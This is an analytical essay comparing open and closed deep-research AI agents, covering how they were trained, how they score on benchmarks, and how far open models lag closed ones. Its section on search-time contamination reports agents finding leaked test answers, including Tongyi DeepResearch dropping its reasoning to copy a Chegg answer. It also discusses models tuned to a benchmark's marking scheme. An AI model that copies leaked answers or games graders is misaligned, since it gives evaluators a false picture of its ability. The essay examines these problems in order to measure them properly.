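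Someone who only wants to repeat the fine-tuning depends much less on closed models, because the tasks and trajectories are public and there is no need to pay Anthropic for them again. Repeating the reinforcement learning is harder, because the agent needs GPT-5-mini or a substitute to read pages and check citations during training. Making new tasks requires a model that can replace Claude. Closed models can also become unavailable, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had in Google's product by the time Xie and colleagues ran a later comparison. Companies may also try to stop others from training on their models' outputs.

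Even after training, QUEST uses GPT-5-mini by default. Each time QUEST visits a page, it sends the text to GPT-5-mini with a note of what it is looking for. GPT-5-mini also condenses the full search history when it gets too long. Xie and colleagues suggest that their smaller models could run locally in biomedical or legal work, where privacy matters. That would protect the user's questions only if a local model also did these two jobs.

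Open models could probably replace some of the closed models that open teams use fairly easily. During reinforcement learning, the open model DeepSeek V3.2 replaced GPT-5-mini about 3% of the time, whenever OpenAI's service hit its request limit. Two small open-weight models gave the same result on 92% of citation checks. A judge with 4 billion parameters was good enough to guide the training, although replacing it with a larger one changed the ranking of three reports on 38% of tasks.

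Writing good tasks may be the hardest job to hand over to an open model. Claude had to search the web, find facts that fit together and set precise conditions for a correct answer, and the team still rejected about two thirds of the tasks with checkable answers. An open model that was worse at this might only need to produce more tasks, or it might only manage easy ones. To find out, a team could build a second set of 8,000 tasks with open models, train the same base model on it and compare the results.

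### DR Tulu 2 and training without a teacher

Ai2 went further towards independence with DR Tulu 2, an agent with only 4 billion parameters that it released on 1 December 2026. The first DR Tulu learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained the new agent from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning alone, without copying a teacher's trajectories.

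The agent practised in what the team calls simulated environments. Each one consists of questions, a way to grade the answers and a search engine that runs on the team's own computers. A framework called DR-Anything builds them in several steps:

1. The team supplies a collection of documents and as few as 100 starting points, such as names or user queries.
2. A research agent explores the collection from each starting point and gathers information that the trainee won't be given.
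3. It uses this information to write a question and the means of grading an answer.
4. The framework works out what searches a trainee would be likely to make, fetches matching pages from the web once, and stores them locally.

Chen and colleagues built environments for general web search, company filings and scientific literature, and trained an agent in each one in turn. Training in finance and science also improved its results in other fields.

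Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* explains why the team moved search from the live web to simulated environments. A single attempt at a task can involve more than 100 searches, and a training run can generate about 10 million. In the team's experiments, the simulated environments cut search fees about 260-fold, from $4,548 to $17.52, and cut the average time an attempt spent waiting for search results from 186 seconds to 0.8.

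Local search probably matters more for its speed than for the money it saves. The final run of the first DR Tulu used 27,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $54,000 at $2 an hour, while its search fees were about $5,000. Nearly eliminating those fees would have saved less than a tenth of the combined bill. But commercial search services limit how many requests a customer can make, so beyond a certain point extra chips sit idle until results arrive. Local search removes that limit. It also let Ai2 train on longer tasks, with up to 150 tool calls and a context of 128,000 tokens. Earlier open agents trained with 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and some made as few as 10 calls per attempt.

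An agent trained on a copy of the web may do badly on the real one. Alibaba's team reported a notable gap between the two and did its final training on the live web. Chen and colleagues, however, found that agents trained in simulation did as well on the live web as those trained with live search. Training raised accuracy there from 27.5% to between 35% and 38%.

The choice of documents may explain the disagreement. Alibaba's local environment was a copy of Wikipedia, while Ai2 collected pages to suit each set of questions. When Chen and colleagues kept the questions the same, training with their expanded collection worked better than training with a fixed one such as Wikipedia. OpenResearcher's collapse without its supporting pages also suggests that the choice of documents matters. Surprisingly, agents trained with a weaker search engine became more persistent and did better on the live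 web afterwards.

### What the DR Tulu 2 scores are compared with

DR Tulu 2 averaged 49.3 on ten benchmarks in web, financial and scientific research. Qwen3.5-4B without DR Tulu 2's training averaged 30.8, according to Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026), a French news summary of the release. The strongest earlier open research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch with a separate model to summarise pages, averaged 39.6. DR Tulu 2 came within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B, a general model almost 100 times its size.

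Ai2's main chart compares DR Tulu 2 only with open models: Tongyi DeepResearch, OpenResearcher, three versions of QUEST, two other small research agents, and the general models Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron 3 Super. The average score therefore puts it ahead of other open agents but doesn't show how it compares with closed ones. On BrowseComp, DR Tulu 2 scored 44.6%, below the 51.5% scored by OpenAI's original deep-research tool.

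Some of DR Tulu 2's rivals may do better than Ai2's comparison suggests. BrowseComp-Plus was the only benchmark where DR Tulu 2 didn't lead the open agents, with 53.1% against 53.6% for the best of them. But OpenResearcher had reported 54.8% on that benchmark and QUEST had reported 61.0%, so Ai2 evidently ran the agents under different conditions. According to the chart's caption, "open agents exclude a page summarizer". QUEST normally relies on one, so it could have been at a particular disadvantage if Ai2 ran it without one.

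QUEST-4B is still a useful comparison because it and DR Tulu 2 both started from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. QUEST-4B learned only by imitation, and in Ai2's tests it scored at least 9.7 points lower than DR Tulu 2. That suggests reinforcement learning can do more for a small model than copying a larger one. But the two agents also trained on different tasks and with different amounts of context, and nobody has tested the two methods on the same tasks.

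### Who wrote the tasks and graded the answers

Ai2 describes DR Tulu 2 as trained "without any distillation", meaning that no other model showed the agent how to search. Another model could still have influenced it by choosing the questions and deciding which answers earned a reward. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues attribute the questions and grading criteria to "a Deep Research agent" without saying which model it ran on. If that model was closed, DR Tulu 2 would share part of QUEST's dependence on closed models, though not its use of 1.36 million examples written largely by GPT-5-mini. If it was open, the project would be the best evidence so far that a team can train a strong research agent without closed models.

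Ai2 released the weights, the environments, and the framework that builds the environments, so other researchers can use an open model to write and grade the tasks, then retrain the agent. Trying this would cost less than rebuilding QUEST's data because researchers wouldn't need to collect search trajectories from a teacher and would pay almost no search fees.

Ai2's agent owes a lot to its base model, Qwen3.5-4B. Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds, and this one could already answer nearly a third of the benchmark questions before Ai2 trained it. Alibaba built the Qwen3.5 family with agents in mind, which may be why Ai2 could skip the training on demonstrations that the first DR Tulu needed. Outsiders can't check whether Alibaba used other companies' models to teach Qwen3.5 agent skills.

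## What equal benchmark scores do and do not show

Claims that open teams have caught up with closed deep-research tools usually rest on a table of benchmark scores. The table for QUEST, an open agent from Ohio State University, is a good one to check because Xie and colleagues explain in detail how they got their numbers. They conclude that QUEST "approaches or even surpasses" leading closed agents. The scores below are for their 35-billion-parameter model, OpenAI's original tool and Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025.

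| Benchmark | QUEST | OpenAI's tool | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 45.5, or 64.6 with restarts | 51.5 | 67.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 61.0, or 69.5 with restarts | – | 83.0 |
| Mind2Web 2 (cited answers) | 30.7 | 28.0 | – |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 60.6 | – | 76.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.2 | 26.6 | 43.2 |
| GAIA | 80.8 | 67.4 | – |
| DeepResearch Bench | 48.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |

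With restarts, QUEST beats OpenAI's tool on all five benchmarks they share. It trails Claude Opus 4.5 on all five that those two share.

Some of QUEST's leads over OpenAI's tool are weaker than they look. Mind2Web 2 has only 120 tasks, so a lead of 2.7 points is about three tasks. On GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, QUEST answered only the text questions (103 on GAIA), while OpenAI's scores include questions with images. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so luck matters much less there, but which tool scores higher depends on how QUEST handles a full context window.

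### What restarts add

The higher BrowseComp score, and with it the 13-point lead over OpenAI's tool, comes from using discard-all restarts in place of QUEST's usual summaries.

The result is odd because Xie and colleagues argue that discard-all is the worse method. An agent that forgets everything has to rediscover facts it has already verified and reread pages. The likely explanation is that a summary also preserves wrong leads, while a restart gives the agent a fresh try.

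A simple model shows how much fresh tries can add. Suppose each try ends with a right answer with probability c, with a wrong answer with probability w, or with a full context and no answer with probability f. If the agent may restart up to k times, its expected score is

c(1 + f + f² + … + fᵏ),

which approaches c / (c + w) as k grows. With c = 0.45, w = 0.25 and f = 0.30, one try scores 45%, one restart raises that to 58.5%, and unlimited restarts give 64%. The real gain from restarts would be smaller than this, because a question that fills the context once will probably do so again. QUEST's lower score isn't from a single try either, since its summaries let it keep searching. Still, the model shows that restarts can add many points without making the agent any better at searching.

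A restart also uses extra searches and tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many its tool used to reach 51.5%, so the comparison doesn't control for usage.

Xie and colleagues could reply that they followed common practice, for which they cite Anthropic and Kimi's developers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) likewise reports 69.0% on BrowseComp for an open model "with context management". OpenAI's tool must also have had some way to handle long searches, though its launch page doesn't describe it. A user who can turn on restarts has no reason to care about the score without them.

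That defence of the 64.6% is fair as long as the other systems get restarts too. On BrowseComp, QUEST leads Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch by 21 points when QUEST uses restarts and by 2 points when it doesn't, but the table has no score for Tongyi DeepResearch with restarts.

### An old baseline and a familiar marking scheme

OpenAI's scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam come from the tool's launch in February 2025, and the other scores in its column are also from 2025. QUEST came out in May 2026, so the table compares QUEST with an early version of OpenAI's product.

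Xie and colleagues had little choice about this. Companies withdraw old versions, so nobody can run the 2025 tool on new questions, and testing the current one requires collecting its reports through the product. The researchers did include newer closed models in their table, and they later compared QUEST's reports with those of current closed tools.

QUEST's training rewarded reports using DeepResearch Bench's own headings and formula, and the team took its rubric trees from Mind2Web 2, a benchmark that some of its members had helped build. An agent trained this way may learn to score well with a particular kind of judge, as well as to do better research. OpenAI launched its tool before DeepResearch Bench existed, so its model can't have had that advantage at launch.

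QUEST's lead on DeepResearch Bench is small enough that a little familiarity with how the benchmark marks reports could account for it. Reversing the benchmark's formula gives the judge's underlying ratings, which are only about 5% higher for QUEST's reports than for those of OpenAI's tool.

The team could reply that these headings are hardly unique to one benchmark, since any reader wants a report to be thorough, insightful, readable and responsive to the request. It could also point out that the finer criteria differed from task to task, and that the judge during training was a small Qwen model, while the benchmark uses Gemini.

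The results on LiveResearchBench, another test of long reports, are stronger evidence. QUEST scored 68.2 and Alibaba's agent 56.3, a wider gap than on DeepResearch Bench. A smaller version of QUEST scored 74.1, just above GPT-5's 73.1. So QUEST evidently learned something about writing reports that carries over to another test. But the table has no LiveResearchBench score for OpenAI's tool, so we can't tell from these results whether QUEST's 1.2-point lead over it is real.

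### Answers found during the test

An agent that searches the live web can come across the test itself, which is why OpenAI blocked several websites for its GAIA test.

How much this search-time contamination helps depends on what the agent finds. Wang and colleagues compared the three types of leak on medical questions.

| Type | What the agent finds | Effect on its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result that points to the benchmark, such as a dataset's download page | Little or none, sometimes negative |
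| Question context | The question's wording or its source passage, without the answer | Mixed |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its answer | Strongly positive |

In one case, Tongyi DeepResearch was working on a medical question when it opened a page containing the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site. It dropped its own reasoning and gave Chegg's answer. In the team's statistical model, an explicit leak made the agent between 2 and 9 times as likely to reach the right answer at a given step. Some websites listed the answer options in a different order, which confused the agent for a step or two before it corrected itself.

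Leaks were common, but they raised scores less than their frequency would suggest. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, Alibaba's agent found explicit answers to almost a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was 87% on the full set and about 85% on the questions without leaked answers, because it could answer most of the leaked questions anyway.

The largest effect Wang and colleagues report is 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This is probably the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no benchmark page turned up. But the team detected an explicit answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, and those can have added at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may be because the two groups of questions weren't equally hard.

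Google's tool is an even clearer example of why the number of leaks is a poor measure of inflation. On 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. It scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so leaked answers and legitimate search results together added a net two correct answers. On harder questions, the same rate of leakage could raise a score much more.

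Limiting an agent to reputable sources doesn't always prevent leaks. Valyu is a commercial research tool that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. It had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes a more direct test. The auditors give an agent the correct answer in one run and a matching wrong answer in another, then check whether it scores higher with the correct one. This distinguishes an agent that relied on a leaked answer from one that merely saw it.

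For BrowseComp, the best evidence comes from an audit in *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, October 2026). They looked for runs in which an agent had requested benchmark-related pages, and used a language model to check whether the content closely matched the question. Some agents had found the reference answers, and others had found records of earlier agents solving the same question. The team then blocked known sources, including dataset pages on Hugging Face and code repositories on GitHub, and filtered out searches that named the benchmark.

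| Open model or agent | Runs with leaks | Accuracy on those runs, before and after blocking | Overall score, before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |

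The inflation is roughly the share of runs with leaks multiplied by the accuracy lost on those runs. For Agents-A1, that is 0.112 × 45.1, or about 5 points. Three of the five lost less than a point, and their order stayed the same.

Blocking moved Agents-A1 from above Pang and colleagues' own agent, Glasseeker-9B, to below it. The team therefore had an interest in the result, although it also published its blocking software for others to use. Blocking a list of known sites misses leaks on pages like Chegg's, and blocking whole repositories can remove pages that an agent might legitimately need.

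### Answers the model already knows

A model can also answer some questions from memory, without searching. Pang and colleagues tested models on BrowseComp questions with no web access and only a single reply. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% correctly, while a group of open models built on Qwen3.5-35B averaged 1.5%. QUEST's larger model has the same base, so memory probably adds very little to its BrowseComp score.

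Larger open models answer many more questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without tools, the open model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4%. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, so these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's. But they show that open models can benefit from memory too.

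Some of this may come from training data that contained the benchmark. Fan and colleagues stress that a model with very broad knowledge can also recognise an obscure person or event from the clues. Checking the training data for copies of the questions wouldn't detect that.

To see how memory can hide a difference in search ability, suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and finds a share s of the rest by searching. Its score is

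S = k + (1 − k)s.

With tools and four attempts, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% of BrowseComp and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 69.8%. Based on their scores without tools, MiniMax found answers to about 51% of the questions it couldn't answer without them, and DeepSeek to about 62%. DeepSeek therefore seems to be better at searching, although its total score is lower. The estimate is rough because a model can answer a question correctly without tools but get it wrong after searching. MiniMax also answered more questions without tools, so the ones it had left may have been harder.

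The same calculation may make some small open agents look better. A model that could answer 28% of the questions from memory and scored 60% overall would have found 44% of the remaining answers. So would a model that could answer 1.5% from memory and scored about 45%, which is close to QUEST's score without restarts.

Fan and colleagues argue that agents often use search mainly to confirm guesses. They removed every supporting document from BrowseComp-Plus but left the search tool working. Six models then averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without tools, so they did worse searching without useful evidence than not searching. The team also traced where each query came from. For every model tested, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the models used fewer than a third of the supporting documents they retrieved.

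These results have other possible explanations. The remaining documents included misleading ones, which could lead an agent away from a correct guess. An agent that declines to give an answer it can't support may be behaving as its developers intended. Skilled human researchers often start with a guess and search for evidence, so queries based on the model's own ideas aren't necessarily a bad sign. The evidence that agents ignore useful documents is harder to explain in other ways.

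### What changes on fresh questions

To reduce the role of memory, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. They took recent events from databases of news, films, games, sports, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and left out anything widely reported. Annotators turned these events into questions with several linked clues. Others checked the answers, confirmed that no older page was enough to answer them, and dropped any question that any of three people could solve within half an hour.

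Without tools, every model scored below 2%. Eleven models then attempted both the old and the new questions, using the same scaffold and search tools. Eight of them are shown below.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 (closed) | 77.3 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| GLM 5.1 (open) | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 67.0 | 40.0 |
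| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 (open) | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 51.4 | 37.6 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 were a point apart on BrowseComp, but DeepSeek led by more than 10 points on the new questions. This is consistent with the formula's suggestion that DeepSeek was the better searcher. GLM 5.1 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on BrowseComp but trailed it by 6 points on the new questions.

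Scores fell by between 14 and 36 points. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the loss of memory, because a separate group of annotators found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones in similar times. But the new questions could still be harder for agents. A recent, little-reported event may appear on only one or two pages, and some of the drop could come from automated page readers failing to open them.

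The claim that old rankings "no longer reliably predict performance" also seems too strong. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version. Most of the change in ranking comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without it, the correlation is about 0.9. BrowseComp still gives a reasonable idea of which models are strong, but its ranking of any two models can be badly wrong.

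On the fresh questions, all four closed models beat all seven open ones, which wasn't true on BrowseComp. But the gap between the best closed model and the best open one shrank from 9 points to 5.

Small trained agents may be further behind than their BrowseComp scores suggest. Glasseeker-9B scored 61.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 59.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. On LiveBrowseComp, which uses fresh questions, it scored 31.3%, compared with Gemini's 51.0%. Memory can't explain this reversal, since it should have helped Gemini more on the old questions. But Glasseeker was 4 points behind GPT-5.2 on BrowseComp and 3 points ahead of it on LiveBrowseComp.

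Pang and colleagues took the closed models' scores from other reports, so the test conditions may have differed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored 38.3% on LiveBrowseComp in Fan and colleagues' scaffold and 48.1% in Pang and colleagues' scaffold. Fresh questions limit how much a model can answer from memory, but scores still depend on the scaffold and the budget. LiveBrowseComp's questions date from the first half of 2026, so later models may have learned some of the answers.

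### Tests closer to professional work

Finding one obscure fact is only a small part of most research jobs. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets agents a broader task, with 400 questions of the kind a financial analyst might investigate. Each question has a cut-off date, and agents can search only the articles published by then, from a collection of more than 100 million. A judge model awards marks for finding facts that were available at the time and for anticipating what happened next. Because all systems use the same collection and search engine, they can't gain from a better search provider or find leaked answers on the live web.

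| System | Overall | Facts before the cut-off | Developments after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1 | 50.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.2 | 46.8 | 12.8 |
| FinanceHarness with Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 32.4 | 45.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.8 | 47.5 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5 (open) | 30.4 | 44.7 | 8.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (open) | 28.2 | 39.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with search only (open) | 25.3 | 36.1 | 8.7 |

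FinanceHarness is the team's own scaffold, with tools for tasks such as valuation and comparing companies. A fairly small open model using it scored within 2 points of all three closed models. Each score has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8, so those differences could be due to chance.

The open and closed models didn't use the same scaffold, though. The closed models ran in a plain ReAct loop with one search tool and a limit of 30 steps. In its own search-only test, the Qwen model was 6 to 9 points behind them. When Xiao and colleagues ran a newer closed model, Claude Opus 5, in FinanceHarness, it scored 44.9, 12.5 points more than Qwen. The near-tie therefore depends on giving the better scaffold only to the open model. The result is still useful to a bank that wants to run a model on its own computers, because a good specialised scaffold can make up for a weaker model.

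The trained open agents (Alibaba's agent, OpenResearcher and MiroThinker) all scored below GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which are general models in a simple search loop. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to unfamiliar tools, because the agents had learned to search the live web. GLM-5 is also about 25 times the size of Alibaba's agent. Research training did help, since Alibaba's agent still beat the similarly sized Qwen3.6-27B with search only. But skill learned with one set of tools doesn't seem to carry over fully to another.

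Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Their similar performance on this work matched their similar scores at that point on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks (164 for Fable and 166 for Astra).

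A month later, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both models and four others in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two leaders again roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. A test with one short correct answer per question would miss most of these faults.

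One reason is that an index averages over different strengths. Lee broke down the scores of the earlier pair in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra was ahead overall and set a record in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test.

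*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law. Epoch's order therefore doesn't settle which model is better, though both evaluations found Astra weak at software engineering. Both tests concern general models, not finished research tools. Still, if two closed models can tie on a broad index and differ by 17 points at one employer's work, a tie between a rebuild and a closed tool on BrowseComp alone is weak evidence of which would do a particular job better.

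### Which comparisons hold up

QUEST's BrowseComp result supports only the narrow claim that an open system allowed to restart its search can beat the score OpenAI's tool had in 2025. Leaks are unlikely to explain the 13-point lead. Even if each leak helped QUEST as much as it helped Agents-A1, about 29% of QUEST's runs would have had to contain one, compared with 11% for the worst agent in the audit. Memorized knowledge is also unlikely to explain the lead, because QUEST's base model has so little of it. The result doesn't show that QUEST searches better for the same effort, because it was behind without restarts.

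The leads of one to three points on DeepResearch Bench and Mind2Web 2 are too small to support a ranking. The 13-point lead on GAIA is larger, but the two systems answered different sets of questions, and OpenAI had blocked an unknown set of websites.

For long reports, the blind comparison by Xie and colleagues is better evidence than the automatic scores. Four people ranked the reports that QUEST and three other systems wrote for the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks, without knowing which system wrote each report. The comparison used current versions of the closed tools, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

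| System | Average rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 1.83 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2.09 |
| QUEST | 2.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.79 |

Alibaba's agent nearly always came last, so the other three mostly shared the first three places. If their order were random on each task, the difference between two average ranks would have a standard error of about 0.14. QUEST's gap of 0.46 to OpenAI's tool is too large to be luck, but its gap of 0.20 to Google's could be. Average ranks don't measure how much better one report is than another. The human judges, who couldn't see the tools' names, considered the same four qualities that QUEST had trained on and weren't asked to check citations. Even so, they placed QUEST, a 35-billion-parameter open model, close to Google's current product and behind OpenAI's, although the automatic score had put it ahead of OpenAI's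 older version.

Comparisons in a shared scaffold are also fairly reliable, because they remove differences in tools and budget. On fresh questions, the leading closed models of early 2026 scored moderately higher than most open ones. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was less than 2 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap that could easily be due to chance on 335 questions. Like other tests of general models, these comparisons leave out the closed products' own scaffolds and research training.

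## How fast closed capability reaches open systems

Open systems matched the BrowseComp score of OpenAI's original tool before the end of 2025. The closed lead is usually measured as a lag, the time between a closed system first reaching a score and an open system matching it. Most recent estimates for general-purpose models fall between three and seven months. For research tools, the dates of reports give a longer lag of about seven to ten months.

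### How to calculate a lag

Take the best open model's score, S, and find T(S), the first date on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least S. On any day t,

lag = t − T(S).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

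When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, its lag was 64 days. The lag grew over the next 29 days only because any lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Release-day figures are therefore lower than averages over time. On release day, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175.

The formula also ignores how far ahead the best closed model is. On 3 December, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, 31 points above Kimi. Nobody knows when an open model will reach that score. The developer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the same warning about GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already had 60.

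### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, up from three months from 2023 to October 2025. It measured the lag by comparing the best open model on each day with the history of closed models on its own index.

Epoch's rule for catching up is lenient. Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Raschka's rule is closer to this stricter version, so his 93 days is better compared with the six-month figure, though the two estimates cover different dates and use different indexes.

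Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of L months then means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/5.5) = 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74.

Mozilla found a shorter doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months.

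In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months as of October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in its own tests, down from six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the newer figure doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

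GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of test matters, because several groups tested it, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag at release in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
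| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The same model was between three and seven months behind. It lagged most on AISI's simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Deep research also takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, so short tests may understate the lag for research tools. But AISI used only a few simulated attacks and treats them as weaker evidence than the short tests.

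### A forecast that the gap would close on 3 December

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the lags between closed and open models on Artificial Analysis's main index. The lags had been shrinking since summer 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin (2026) also explained why the forecast could be wrong in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*.

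Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 Artificial Analysis measures. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months throughout the period. Open models' lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately. The gap on the main index therefore shrank more because of coding than because open models were catching up generally.

On 3 December, open models were three months behind closed ones on Raschka's index, which is not quite the same index that Dborin used but comes from the same company. The flat average was the better predictor. Any forecast from Mozilla's two doubling times needs the same caution, since it also assumes that both trends will continue unchanged.

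Cloutier and colleagues found that catch-up time halves with each generation, which is consistent with a flat average gap. They timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, such as the first reasoning model. Closed developers keep improving their models after that first release, so open developers can reach each era's starting point sooner and still stay about five months behind the current leader.

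### Models that only their makers can use

All these figures start from the day a closed model became public, though its developer had it earlier. For example, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, put a version of it into deep research on 2 February 2025, and released the model itself on 16 April. A lag counted from the release is 117 days shorter than one counted from the announcement, a difference about as long as Epoch's average lag.

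Open developers also test their models before releasing them. If a closed developer holds its model for h_c months and an open developer holds its own for h_o, then

lag between the laboratories = public lag + h_c − h_o.

If a closed system is released four months after it is built and an open one is released after one month, a public lag of four months means an actual lag of seven. Outsiders rarely know either delay. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low because leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. It also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones.

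Public dates are the right ones for customers, who can't use an unreleased model, but internal dates matter more for working out how long a technical lead lasts.

### A lag for research tools

General-model figures also don't show how long it took to match a finished research tool. We can estimate that from BrowseComp, where OpenAI's tool scored 51.5%. We measure each lag from 2 February 2025, when the tool went on sale. OpenAI published the score in April, so measuring from then would shorten each lag by about two months.

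Open systems were far behind for the first six months. In August 2025, *BrowseMaster* (2025) described its agent as the first open-source one to pass 30%. Over the next four months, open systems reached OpenAI's score in three ways.

| How the open system ran | System | Date | Score | Days since OpenAI's launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents in parallel, with their answers combined | Tongyi DeepResearch, "heavy" mode | 16 September 2025 | 58.3% | 226 |
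| One agent with context management | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 60.2% | 277 |
| One agent without context management | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 51.4% | 302 |

The first date is when Alibaba ran its tests, according to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*. The other two are release dates. Context management includes full restarts and milder ways of trimming an agent's history.

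DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.1 points below OpenAI's tool, a gap of about one question. It had caught up under Epoch's generous rule, but not quite under the strict one. A margin that small could easily depend on the grader, since *GLM-5* (2026) reports that BrowseComp scores shift with the judge model and its instructions.

Restarts and other forms of context management raise scores considerably, but the lags with and without them are only 25 days apart because strong open models arrived in quick succession. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), context management raised the result from 51.4% to 67.6%, largely because over a fifth of the questions overflowed the model's context window. Discard-all restarts added 10.6 points for the medical search agent in *QuarkMedSearch* (2026). The lag with restarts may be shorter than 277 days, since Alibaba's agent scored 43.4% in ordinary runs in September and a gain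 like the medical agent's would have put it past OpenAI's tool.

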